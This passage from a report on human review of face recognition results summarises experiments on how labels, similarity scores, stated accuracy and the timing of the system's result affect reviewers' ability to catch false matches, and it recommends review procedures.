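The last row is the closest to an ordinary candidate list. The second row shows the best result that fillers could achieve here, which is only a small gain over a single photograph. Students also identified the culprit less often in a line-up than in a single comparison, and they picked a filler in 22% of the line-ups that included the culprit. Fillers protect suspects by drawing away some of the wrong choices, but they also draw away some of the right ones, and they don't make people better at telling faces apart. Yuen reports a similar effect in a fingerprint experiment, where fillers led to fewer false matches and slightly fewer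 correct ones.

This method is likely to be harder to apply when the suspect comes from a face search. Research assistants chose Yuen's fillers by hand to resemble the culprit. A face recognition system picks its candidates from perhaps ten million people, and an agency's far smaller collection of known-innocent faces will rarely contain lookalikes as close as those candidates. The reviewer would then easily dismiss the fillers, and an innocent candidate would look plausible by comparison.

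Suppose that reviewers make a false match 40% of the time when shown a list of five strangers, and 55% of the time when five equally convincing fillers are added. (All rates here are invented.) Half of the errors now fall on fillers, so the rate of false accusation drops from 40% to 27.5%. If the fillers are weak, attracting only a tenth of the errors and raising the total only to 42%, the rate of false accusation is still about 38%, even though the reviewer's work has doubled.

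An agency that wants to try adding known-innocent faces (fillers) to its candidate lists should first test them on people who have not seen the case. These people choose the face on the list that looks most like the probe, without knowing which faces are fillers. If they hardly ever choose a filler, the fillers don't look enough like the probe to protect anyone.

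## Which of the system's results to show

The system compares two faces before a reviewer sees them, and the screen can show the result as a label ("match" or "no match"), a similarity score, or both. It can also show the system's overall accuracy or an explanation such as a heat map. Any of these might help a reviewer judge when to trust the system. In experiments, people get more pairs right when they see an accurate system's answers, but they also tend to miss errors they would have caught alone.

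### Match and mismatch labels

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested labels like those officers see when supervising passport gates. Students compared 210 pairs of photographs, 195 of which showed the same person. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for 20%. In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 students that some labels were wrong and to ignore them all. In the second, they told another 30 that most labels were right but to check each pair carefully.

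| Instruction | Pairs | Correct with a right label | Correct with "unresolved" | Correct with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students who were trying to ignore the labels still did worse when the label was wrong. Asking students to check each pair, as most agencies ask reviewers to do, seems to have increased the labels' influence. The last row matters most for catching false matches. Compared with "unresolved", a correct "different" label raised accuracy by only one point, while a wrong "same" label lowered it by 21 points.

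A third experiment gave students reason to trust the labels. They first judged 140 pairs that were all labelled correctly, and for the first 70 they learned after each answer whether they were right. They then judged a final 70 pairs, some of which were wrongly labelled. Accuracy was 25 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones on same-person pairs, and 39 points lower on different-person pairs. Reviewers who work with an accurate system similarly see a long run of correct results before an error. But the 39-point figure comes from little data, because each of the 30 students saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people.

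A label could do harm by drawing attention away from the faces, which would lower sensitivity (d'), or by changing how much resemblance a person requires before answering "same", which would shift response bias (c). Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, set out to separate these effects. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 pairs of faces, and analysed the answers of the 343 who judged two pairs of celebrities correctly. One group saw no labels. The others read that a computer, or another person, had already decided about each pair. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these people and "different" for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

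| Label | Different-person pairs accepted | Same-person pairs recognised | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in sensitivity could be due to chance, but the change in response bias between the two labels was reliable. People could apparently still see the differences between two faces, but they accepted a weaker resemblance when the label read "same". Howard and colleagues describe the change as a full step on their seven-point scale of certainty. That is true of answers near the middle, where people were unsure, but the average rating moved by 0.39 of a step.

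The label had almost the same effect whether the earlier decision had supposedly been made by a computer or a person. False matches were 8.7 points more common with "same" than with "different" when the label came from a computer, and 8.3 points more common when it came from a person. Distrust of the source evidently gave little protection, since the effects were similar even though 18% of the volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify someone, compared with 8% of those asked about computers.

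Labels may have more influence when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the test with a digital mask over one of the two faces. Without masks, people accepted as the same person 16% of different-person pairs labelled "different" and 21% of those labelled "same". With masks, the figures were 13% and 33%. The masks made people less accurate, but they were just as certain of their answers. A blurred CCTV face also leaves the reviewer with less to compare, though in a different way, so a label may be just as persuasive there.

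### Better with help, but worse than the system

Labels that are wrong 20% or 50% of the time don't represent a modern system well. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) simulated a much more accurate one. In their first experiment, 53 people judged 84 difficult pairs alone and then another 84 with the system's answers on the screen. They knew the system was right 97.6% of the time (82 of the 84 pairs). Their accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5%, while a group without help stayed at about 75%. The correct answers helped most with the hardest pairs.

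Simply copying the system would have given a score of 97.6%. People with its help got about 70 pairs right, so they must have overruled between 12 and 14 of its 82 correct answers, depending on how many of its two errors they caught. They were also worse at catching those errors than people working alone. When the system gave the wrong answer, accuracy fell by about 15 points on pairs of different people and by 5 points on pairs of the same person. (These averages come from only two pairs of each kind.)

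People may fail to correct a system even when its mistakes are obvious. Carragher and Hancock made a simulated system give wrong answers to pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly in earlier experiments. They predicted that people would notice these errors, accept the system's other answers, and so outperform it. Instead, people averaged 83% with the system's help, while the system alone scored 90.5%. People also did worse on the easy pairs when the label was wrong. Some of the errors that reviewers miss are therefore ones they would probably have caught without a label.

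The real algorithm behind the simulation in these experiments had judged all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers created errors by changing some of its answers. Genuine false matches at a strict threshold may be harder for people to catch than these artificial ones. The participants were also members of the public, who had less reason to be careful than someone whose mistake could lead to an arrest.

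Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, summarise a 2024 follow-up by Carragher and colleagues, in which people with more trust in automation improved more with a system's help. This is not evidence that trust helps people to catch errors, because anyone who agrees more often with a system that is nearly always right will score higher. The people who equalled or beat the system in that study were already better than the others at matching faces without help.

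### How average accuracy can hide missed errors

A reviewer's overall accuracy combines two very different tasks: accepting the system's correct results and rejecting its errors. If the system is right on a share p of pairs, and the reviewer is right on a share a of those pairs and a share b of the rest, then:

overall accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

In an invented example, a system judges 1,000 pairs of faces and gets 950 right. Without seeing the system's labels, a reviewer gets 80% of the pairs right, both when the system is right and when it is wrong. With the labels, the reviewer gets 90% right when the system is right and 50% right when it is wrong.

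| Who decides | Right when the system is right (950 pairs) | Right when the system is wrong (50 pairs) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer without labels | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Reviewer with labels | 855 | 25 | 880 |
| System alone | 950 | 0 | 950 |

The labels raise overall accuracy from 80% to 88%, but the reviewer catches 15 fewer of the system's errors. Correct results outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so each percentage point gained on the correct results makes up for 19 points lost on the errors. This imbalance grows as the system improves. If a system is right 99.9% of the time, a reviewer could go from catching every error to catching none, and a gain of just over a tenth of a point on the correct results would keep overall accuracy the same. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, where labels were right only half the time, gains and losses roughly cancelled out and accuracy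 stayed between 73% and 75%.

There is still a case for showing the label, because in this example it stops the reviewer from overturning 95 correct results. Such mistakes are common when people work without the label, as they did in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues. If a licensing office delays a genuine applicant every time a reviewer overturns a correct match, it might reasonably accept 15 more missed errors in exchange for 95 fewer delays.

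But an office that cared only about overall accuracy would do better still by accepting every result and doing without the reviewer. It pays for a reviewer to catch the 50 errors, so it needs to measure separately how many errors the reviewer catches and how many correct results the reviewer overturns, then decide how many overturned correct results it will accept for each error caught. With labels, the reviewer in the table overturns 95 correct results and catches 25 errors, a ratio of nearly four to one. Without labels, the reviewer overturns 190 correct results and catches 40 errors, or nearly five to one. Labels slightly improve the ratio, but they also lead the reviewer to intervene less often.

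### Similarity scores

Unlike a label, a score shows how close a pair came to the threshold. In the experiments by Kokje and colleagues, most of the algorithm's errors were close to its threshold. A reviewer who knew this could look harder at borderline pairs and accept the algorithm's decisions on the others more readily.

People have not used scores in this way in tests. Carragher and Hancock gave 48 people a score from 0 to 1 along with each label, and told them that the system reported a match above 0.50. The system got two pairs wrong, and their scores of 0.45 and 0.55 were the closest to the threshold. Accuracy rose by 10 points over working alone, compared with 8 points for people who saw only labels, but that two-point difference could be due to chance.

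Kokje and colleagues had 75 people judge 160 pairs, half with a label alone and half with a label and a percentage. Accuracy was 1.13 points higher with the percentage, and people gave more "definite" answers. The whole improvement came from pairs on which the algorithm was right. When it was wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentage, but the difference was not reliable. The percentage seems to have made people more willing to agree with the label without helping them notice when it was wrong.

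A score shown without a label may affect people differently. In an experiment by Mueller and colleagues (2024), described by Kokje and colleagues, people saw either labels or scores. Neither group was more accurate overall, but those who saw scores gave less biased answers. Labels influenced people by a similar amount on every pair, while a score's influence depended on how high it was. Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score on its own makes people weigh the evidence, while a score next to a label mainly makes the label more convincing. This remains a hypothesis because the two experiments differed in other ways, including how rare the different-person pairs were.

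Percentages are especially easy to misread. The algorithm used by Kokje and colleagues calculates a distance between two faces, from 0 to 1, and reports a match if the distance is no more than 0.40. The researchers subtracted the distance from 1 to get the percentage, so anything below 60% counts as a mismatch. A pair at a distance of 0.42 would appear as "58%" beside the label "mismatch", but many people would take 58% to mean that the two photographs probably show the same person.

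No fixed formula can convert such a score into a probability, because the probability also depends on where the pair came from. Suppose that nearly all same-person pairs score 62% or more, and that one different-person pair in 10,000 does. At a passport gate where one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, nearly everyone who scores 62% or more is genuine. In a search of a database of a million strangers, about 100 will score that high. Even if the right person is also in the database, a photograph picked at random from those scoring 62% or more has only about a 1% chance of being theirs.

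A screen could replace the number with words such as "close to the threshold". This would avoid the false precision, but "well above the threshold" could still make a reviewer less careful with close lookalikes. The software can make better use of the score without displaying it, for example by sending borderline pairs to a more skilled reviewer or allowing more time for them. Kokje and colleagues mention the related idea of referring only uncertain cases to people. That would save work, but nobody would check the false matches with high scores.

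### The system's stated accuracy

Kokje and colleagues tested whether telling people how accurate a system is helps them match faces. In the study, 94 people judged four rounds of 48 pairs, one round without a system and one each with a system described as 95% accurate, 70% accurate and of "unknown" accuracy. All three descriptions referred to the same algorithm, which was right on about 93% of the pairs.

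People did better than on their own when the figure was 95% or unknown. With a figure of 70%, the improvement could have been due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, people improved most when they had no figure, but the differences among the three descriptions could also have been due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to display a figure and at most a weak reason to hide one.

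Carragher and Hancock found much the same when the accuracy figures people were given were true. When a system was right 93% of the time, using it raised accuracy by 7.4 points for people who knew the figure and 7.0 points for people told only that it was right on "most" pairs. A system that was right 55% of the time neither helped nor harmed either group. People seem to work out roughly how good a system is by using it, presumably by noticing how often its answers differ from theirs on pairs that look easy. This method will fail when the reviewer is wrong and the system is right.

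Barragan and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that reviewers should know that algorithms make errors. In their second study, people compared masked faces while seeing labels from a system described as 65% or 95% accurate, though the labels were right only half the time. The labels shifted response bias (c) by 0.16 and 0.25 respectively, compared with 0.45 in the earlier study, which had given no accuracy figure. The rates of false matches suggest a more limited benefit.

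| Accuracy that people read beside masked faces | Different-person pairs accepted when labelled "different" | Different-person pairs accepted when labelled "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 33% |
| 95% | 21% | 32% |
| 65% | 24% | 29% |

The last column hardly fell, though it matters most for a reviewer whose job is to catch false matches. The gap between the two columns narrowed mainly because people made more false matches on pairs with a correct "different" label. They relied less on the labels in general, including correct ones that could have helped them avoid a mistake. The comparison is also uncertain because the first row comes from a separate study with only 50 people in that group.

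An overall accuracy figure can also mislead an officer looking at an alert. Suppose that 10,000 people walk past a camera, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the system is right about 95% of those on the list and 95% of those who are not. It correctly flags 19 people on the watchlist and wrongly flags 499 others. An officer who reads "95% accurate" beside one of these alerts may think that it is almost certainly right, but fewer than 4% of the alerts are. The share of recent alerts that proved correct would be more useful, provided that the agency can check alerts by some means other than the officers' own judgements. Like any such figure, it may mainly change how readily officers answer "same", so the agency should test its effect on both kinds of error.

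### Heat maps and other explanations

A heat map colours the parts of a face that most affected the similarity score. To make one, the software can cover each small patch of one photograph in turn, recalculate the score, and colour the patch according to how far the score fell. If covering the eyes lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.50 and covering the mouth lowers it only to 0.67, the eyes appear in a strong colour and the mouth in a faint one.

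Such a map could expose some errors. If the strongest colour falls on identical glasses in both photographs, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the match. The map would be much less useful for lookalikes. Two strangers with similar eyes can produce the same map as two photographs of one person, because the map shows where the algorithm found a resemblance, not whether that resemblance is rare enough to identify someone.

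The map may also direct the reviewer to the wrong places. A mole too small to affect the score will have no colour on the map, although it may be the best evidence that two lookalikes are different people. A reviewer who looks only at the coloured areas is also more likely to repeat the algorithm's mistakes.

None of the face-matching experiments described above included a heat map, so this argument rests on how the maps work and on findings from other fields. Kokje and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations of an AI system's advice did little to improve decisions, and others in which explanations, even misleading ones, increased people's trust. Their own result fits this pattern, since showing percentages made people more certain but no better at rejecting wrong advice.

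An agency considering heat maps should test them on pairs its own system got wrong, and count how many of these errors reviewers catch with and without the maps. Reviewers' opinions of the maps would be no better a guide than their opinions of feature training.

### What reviewers can infer anyway

Hiding a label works only if the reviewer can't guess what it would have been. An officer who receives a live alert knows that the system found a match, and one who checks travellers rejected by a passport gate knows that it didn't. In these tasks, the screen can at least show the question "Do these photographs show the same person?" instead of "Match: 97%" in large coloured letters. No experiment described here compared the two wordings, so the benefit may be small.

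Leaving out the label should matter more when one reviewer checks both matches and non-matches, as in an audit of a sample of the system's decisions. Leaving out scores should matter in all of these tasks. An officer who knows that an alert passed the threshold does not need to know that it passed by a wide margin.

A sensible default is therefore to hide labels, scores and heat maps while the reviewer compares the faces. The software should still store them, so the agency can later find out which errors its reviewers catch. General information about the system's accuracy fits better in training, where there is time to explain what accuracy figures measure and show examples of real errors.

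This default will reduce overall accuracy somewhat, especially with poor images. At 10 pixels between the eyes, for example, the algorithm that Merino and colleagues tested did far better than untrained people. Seeing the algorithm's label would have raised those people's scores considerably, but only because they would have copied it. If an agency then recorded that both the system and a reviewer had found a match, an investigator could easily mistake one piece of evidence for two.

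## When to show the system's result

A screen that hides the system's result at first can show it when the reviewer asks for it, after the reviewer has recorded a first answer, or only if that answer disagrees with the system. In experiments on face matching, none of these options clearly improved overall accuracy over showing the result together with the images, but they did change which errors people made. People caught more of the system's errors in their first answers, before seeing any result, than in their final ones.

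### Anchoring

People who see a number or an opinion before making a judgement tend to give an answer closer to it than they otherwise would. Psychologists call this anchoring. It may explain why people in the experiment by Howard and colleagues accepted a weaker resemblance when the label read "same".

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect in a different visual task. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI system gave a confidence percentage for each finding and marked those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw these results from the start, and eight saw them only after giving provisional answers.

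Findings just above the 60% cut-off should look much like findings just below it. But radiologists who saw the results from the start reported 48% of the findings scored between 60% and 65%, and only 20% of those scored between 55% and 59%. The gap was 28 points, compared with 15 points (40% and 25%) for those who answered first. The extra 13 points roughly measure how strongly the triangle influenced people who saw it early.

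Reviewers who answer before seeing the system's result can expose its errors. Suppose the system is wrong about 5% of pairs, a reviewer working alone is wrong about 20%, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. Both are then wrong about only 1% of pairs, so comparing their answers would expose four-fifths of the system's errors. If seeing the system's label persuades the reviewer to accept half of those errors, the comparison exposes only the other half. In practice, the two kinds of error are related, so four-fifths is too optimistic.

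### Delayed advice in other tasks

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before they followed an AI system. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to ask for them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

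When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the three delayed designs combined and 49% without any AI. The delay recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Over all meals, accuracy was almost the same with immediate and delayed suggestions (56% and 57%), which implies that people with delayed suggestions also made less use of correct ones. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment can't show whether asking, answering first or waiting works best.

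In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's results revised only 70 of 10,560 answers afterwards. On findings about which radiologists usually agree, this group was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong and 94% of the time when it was right. The corresponding figures for the group that saw the AI's results immediately were 62% and 96%. The differences are small, and both groups were small.

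Radiologists in both groups averaged just over three minutes per image, so answering before seeing the AI's result did not take longer. But those who answered first rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work, and they found its results useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. An agency that adopts this sequence should expect some complaints, even if reviews take no longer.

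Sticking to a first answer helps when the AI is wrong and does harm when it is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten data sets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines, but none on face matching. When correct advice contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted it only 34% of the time. When the contradicting advice was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. (Asking a second person to settle disagreements was more accurate on average than giving advice, but less accurate when the AI was wrong.)

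### Showing the result on request

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested delaying the system's result for pairs of faces in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a second paper from the group that studied percentages and stated accuracy. In all three experiments, members of the public compared frontal photographs of men with help from a real algorithm that was correct for 92.5% of the pairs. They knew the algorithm could be wrong but not how often.

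In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs each. For half of the pairs, a "match" or "mismatch" label appeared with the faces. For the other half, people could press a key to see it, and did so on 26.5% of trials. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

People followed the label more often when they had asked for it. Requesting the label made them more accurate than always seeing it if the system was right, but not if it was wrong. When they requested a label that turned out to be wrong, their average accuracy was the lowest of any condition. When they didn't ask, they did best on the system's errors but missed correct labels that would have helped them. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask when they are unsure. If so, a request button shows reviewers the label when they are least able to reject a wrong one.

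In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the label and could ask for a similarity rating, a percentage like the one in the group's other paper. They asked on only 12.6% of trials, and again overall accuracy did not improve. This time they agreed with the system less often after asking, probably because they asked when they already doubted the label. After asking, they were less accurate when the label was right. They were more accurate on average when it was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance.

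People asked for the rating more often when the system's label was wrong (19.9% of pairs) than when it was right (12.0%). In 1,000 trials, that makes about 15 requests on the 75 wrong labels and 111 on the 925 right ones. The label is therefore wrong in about 12% of the trials where people ask for the rating, compared with 7.5% of all trials. An agency could log requests as a weak sign of doubt, but it would need much better evidence to overturn a result.

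### An alert when the reviewer disagrees

The third experiment tested a disagreement alert. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without help, 40 with the label always visible, and 40 with the alert. In the alert condition, people answered first. They saw the system's result and answered again only if it contradicted their first answer. Each condition produced 3,440 decisions, and the system was right in 3,182 of them and wrong in 258.

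The published percentages make it possible to reconstruct what happened in the alert condition.

| Decisions in the alert condition | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer agreed with the system, so no alert appeared | 2,844 | 66 |
| First answer disagreed, so an alert appeared | 338 | 192 |
| After the alert, the person kept the first answer | 138 | 161 |
| After the alert, the person switched to the system's answer | 200 | 31 |

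The alert led people to correct 200 mistakes and to change 31 correct answers. Accuracy rose from 88.3% for first answers to 93.2% for final ones. The next table compares the final errors with the errors people made when the label was always visible.

| Final decision | Label always visible | Alert on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct system result | 192 (5.58%) | 138 (4.01%) |
| Accepted a wrong result shown on the screen | 73 (2.12%) | 31 (0.90%) |
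| Made the same error as the system, with no alert | not applicable | 66 (1.92%) |
| All errors | 265 (7.70%) | 235 (6.83%) |
| Overall accuracy | 92.30% | 93.17% |

People were more accurate with either sequence than without help. With alerts, they also did slightly better than the system's 92.5% accuracy, by 23 decisions out of 3,440. The difference between the two sequences was small enough to be due to chance.

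People caught 72% of the system's errors when the label was always visible and 62% with alerts. They ended up agreeing with the system's errors in 73 decisions (2.12%) with labels and 97 (2.82%) with alerts. The second row shows people accepting fewer wrong results with alerts because it leaves out the 66 shared errors.

Kokje and colleagues note that alerts do better if the comparison leaves out the cases in which no alert appeared. But this is unfair to the label condition, because the omitted cases are failures that probably involve the most deceptive faces. The 73 errors in the label condition presumably include similar cases, which stay in the comparison.

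### Two ways of counting rejected advice

The paper also warns that delayed advice reduces overreliance "at the cost of underreliance on correct advice". Underreliance means rejecting the system's result when it is right, but the table shows less of it with alerts. The warning and the table's result can both be true because they are based on different denominators.

Of the 3,182 pairs that the system judged correctly, people rejected its result for 138 (4.3%) with alerts and 192 (6%) when the label was always visible. Those 138 rejections were 40.83% of the 338 correct alerts, but that rate isn't comparable with the 6% for labels. An alert appears only when someone has just given a different answer, so all 338 correct alerts concerned pairs that the person had got wrong. The correct labels also covered many easy pairs that people would have judged correctly anyway.

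Alerts may even have influenced people more than labels did. The same people judged comparable pairs with labels and with alerts, so without help they would probably have made about 338 mistakes in each condition on the pairs that the system got right. They made 192 with labels and 138 with alerts. On the pairs that the system got wrong, people's first answers repeated 66 of its errors. That number rose to 73 with labels and 97 with alerts. This estimate is rough because people in the label condition gave no first answer.

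The results on the system's errors are the least certain part of the experiment. The 258 decisions cover only nine pairs of faces and combine false matches with missed matches. The participants were also not professional reviewers.

### Errors that raise no alert

An alert that appears when the reviewer and the system disagree can't reveal an error they share. If both mistake two brothers for the same man, no alert appears. Reviewers who know how the alert works will then infer that the system agrees with them, which may make them more confident in the mistake.

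People and systems make errors on the same pairs more often than they would if they failed independently. In the alert experiment, people's first answers were wrong on 11.7% of all pairs. At that rate, they would have repeated about 30 of the system's 258 errors, but they repeated 66 (25.6%). They were wrong on 10.6% of the pairs that the system got right.

The problem is worse when reviewers see only pairs that the system has reported as matches. An alert can then appear only after a reviewer answers "different", and it always prompts a change to "same". It can keep reviewers from rejecting a correct match, but not from accepting a false one.

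Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, of which 900 are correct and 100 are false. A reviewer working alone wrongly rejects 300 of the correct matches and catches 79 of the false ones, roughly the rates that Edakoth and colleagues found for untrained people and the highest-scoring lookalikes. If the screen shows an alert whenever the reviewer disagrees with the system, it shows 379 alerts. Suppose the reviewer changes their answer after 59% of the alerts where the system is right and 16% of those where it is wrong, as people did in the alert experiment. The wrongly rejected matches then fall from 300 to 123, but the false matches caught also fall, from 79 to 66. The other 21 false matches raise no alert because the reviewer already agrees with the system.

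Finding an error that the system and the reviewer share requires evidence that neither has used, such as another photograph or an identity document. A screen can also prompt the reviewer to look more closely before every "same" answer, whatever the system's result. The short feature form described earlier does this.

### Keeping the first answer

*The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), an honours thesis from the University of Adelaide, tested the remaining sequence, in which the result always appears after a first answer. In the test, 74 people judged 80 pairs of faces. For each pair, they answered "same" or "different", saw the result of a simulated system that was right 95% of the time, and answered again. The thesis compared them with 74 people from another study who saw the result together with the faces.

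On pairs that the system got wrong, people who answered first were right 64.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the other group. The author had expected them to be better at overruling the system's errors. When they changed an answer, they nearly always moved towards the system's result. Their second answers were 9.3 percentage points more accurate than their first on pairs that the system got right, and 13.9 points less accurate on pairs that it got wrong.

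This means that their first answers had been right on 78.4% of the system's errors. The alert experiment shows a similar loss.

| When people gave the answer | System errors caught, Kokje and colleagues | System errors caught, Adelaide thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any result | 74% | 78% |
| With the result visible from the start | 72% | 68% |
| After a first answer and then the result or an alert | 62% | 65% |

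(The first and last rows follow from the published figures, except for the 65%, which the thesis reports.) In both experiments, people caught the most errors before they saw a result, but they lost more than that advantage when asked to reconsider. The evidence is thin because the thesis has not been peer reviewed, includes only four pairs that the system got wrong, and takes its two groups from separate studies. Still, the change went in the same direction in both experiments.

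In a second experiment in the thesis, 56 students saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds. The time limit did not reliably change their overall accuracy or how often they switched answers. When the system was wrong, students who were "definitely" sure of their first answer still moved towards the system's answer 43% of the time, by switching or becoming less certain. Confidence therefore only partly protects reviewers from being swayed by a wrong result.

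### Matching the sequence to the aim

An agency that uses reviewers to catch false matches should record each reviewer's first answer before showing them any result from the system. It should also prevent reviewers from changing their own answer from "different" to "same" just because the system disagrees. The agency can refer the disagreement to a colleague, and it should keep the first answer on record whatever the outcome.

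An alert is more suitable when the main problem is that reviewers overturn too many correct results. A licensing office might use one to reduce delays for genuine applicants, if it accepts that reviewers will catch fewer of the system's errors. Kokje and colleagues recommend delayed advice for high-risk work such as passport control. Their figures support this recommendation for a recorded first answer, but not for an alert that invites the reviewer to change that answer.

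Showing the result immediately makes sense when someone will check the person's identity by other means and an error by the reviewer would do little harm. Saving time is a weaker reason, since the radiologists who answered before seeing the result were no slower. Of the four sequences, a button for requesting the result has the least support. If an agency wants one, the button should work only after the reviewer has given a first answer.

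Reviewers may not like the sequence that catches the most errors. *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task* (Salehi, Chiou and colleagues, 2021) found a similar conflict in an experiment on how often an automated system should hand face comparisons to people. When the system handed over more cases, people were better at telling faces apart, but they had a heavier workload, got through fewer cases and trusted the system less.

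### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists use a stricter version of the answer-first sequence, called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner studies the evidence of unknown origin and writes down what it shows before seeing the sample from a known person and comparing the two. Other relevant information follows in stages, and the examiner records a judgement before each one. Examiners may revise an earlier judgement, but the original stays in the record with the reason for the change. They never see information irrelevant to the comparison, such as a suspect's criminal record.

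The first step matters because the known sample can itself bias the reviewer. Suppose a CCTV still shows a dark patch on a man's cheek. A reviewer who sees only the still might write "mole or shadow, unclear". If a custody photograph with a mole on the same cheek is already on the screen, the reviewer may see a mole in the still too, and then count it as evidence that both images show the same man.

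A review screen could first show the probe image alone and ask the reviewer to describe its clearest features in a few words. It would then show the candidates, followed by the system's result once the reviewer had answered, and finally any case details the investigator needs. The reviewer would need to give only one description per search. If each took 20 seconds, a passport officer who checks 60 lists a day would spend an extra 20 minutes. The idea is based on an analogy with forensic work, because none of the experiments described here tested it with people reviewing face searches.

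No order of presentation can completely hide a result that the task implies. Shuffling a candidate list hides which face the system ranked first, but reviewers still know that the system selected every face on the list for its resemblance to the probe.

This selection makes a "same" answer weaker evidence than it seems, even when the reviewer sees no labels or scores. At the rates Edakoth and colleagues measured, a "same" answer multiplies the odds that two images show the same person by nearly 8 (0.67/0.085) for pairs in the lowest interval of similarity scores, but by only about 3 (0.67/0.21) for pairs in the highest.

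## Recording the answer and adding a second reviewer

The simplest answer form has two buttons, "same" and "different". A reviewer who can't decide still has to press one, and the record then looks the same as that of a confident decision. A graded scale records the reviewer's doubt, so the agency can decide later how much certainty it needs before it acts.

### Two buttons or a graded scale

In an invented example, a reviewer rates 100 same-person pairs and 100 lookalike pairs on a five-point scale.

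| Answer | Same-person pairs | Lookalike pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly same | 45 | 5 |
| Probably same | 25 | 12 |
| Unsure | 12 | 18 |
| Probably different | 11 | 30 |
| Certainly different | 7 | 35 |

A police unit that checks every lead by other means could follow up all pairs rated "unsure" or higher. It would find 82 of the 100 true matches and pursue 35 false ones. A licensing office that cancels licences could act only on "certainly same". It would find 45 true matches and act on five false ones. If either agency treats both "same" answers as matches, it gets 70 true matches and 17 false ones.

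With only two buttons, the reviewer has to guess on the 30 "unsure" pairs. If half of the same-person pairs and half of the different-person pairs among them are marked "same", true matches rise from 70 to 76 and false matches from 17 to 26. An agency might accept that exchange, but it can no longer choose, because nobody can pick out the guesses afterwards.

When reviewers answer on a scale, whoever counts the answers must decide how to treat "unsure". Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, counted it as a match in one analysis and as a non-match in another. Edakoth and colleagues counted "I am not sure" as "different". Any of these rules can be reasonable, but they give different error rates, so an agency should choose its rule before it looks at the results.

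People also use scales differently. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners used all seven points of a scale, while super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends. An answer of "certainly same" may therefore be weaker evidence from one reviewer than from another. None of the studies described here compared scales of different lengths, but five points are probably enough for quick review, since few reviewers could explain the difference between a 3 and a 4 on an 11-point scale.

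### When to answer "inconclusive"

The form should offer "cannot compare these images" and "inconclusive" as separate answers instead of a single "unsure". "Cannot compare these images" means the images are too poor to compare, which a better photograph may fix. "Inconclusive" means the reviewer compared good images and found the evidence evenly balanced, so the case needs a more skilled reviewer or other evidence of identity.

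People may not use the button well even when they have it. In *A forensic facial examiner and professional team advantage for masked face identification*, Noyes, Moreton and colleagues (2025) gave 20 difficult pairs of faces to 61 examiners, 39 professional teams and 84 members of the public. One face in each pair wore a mask. Participants answered on the −5 to 5 scale described earlier, where 0 meant "no support" either way.

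Members of the public answered 0 for only 3.4% of pairs and got 39.1% wrong, while examiners answered 0 for 8.8% and got 16.4% wrong. On the pairs each group found hardest, examiners and teams used 0 more often, while the public mostly made more mistakes. Like the public, reviewers with little training may need practice in recognising when the evidence is too weak.

Noyes and colleagues consider "no support" preferable to a wrong identification in forensic work. But a reviewer who gives that answer to every hard pair will make few errors and be of little use, so an agency should report the share of inconclusive answers alongside the error rates. It also needs to decide what happens after an inconclusive answer. An officer at a border can't leave a traveller's identity unresolved, so the next step there should be questions or another document.

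### What the record should hold

An agency can learn from a mistaken decision only if it can reconstruct what the reviewer saw and when. The list below adds to the earlier advice on logging image adjustments and first answers.

| What to store | What it can reveal later |
|---|---|
| The original files, and the images as displayed, with their crop, size and brightness | Whether a mole or scar was visible to the reviewer |
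| Any edits to the probe before the search | Whether the match depended on detail that software had added |
| The candidates, in the order shown | Whether reviewers favour certain positions |
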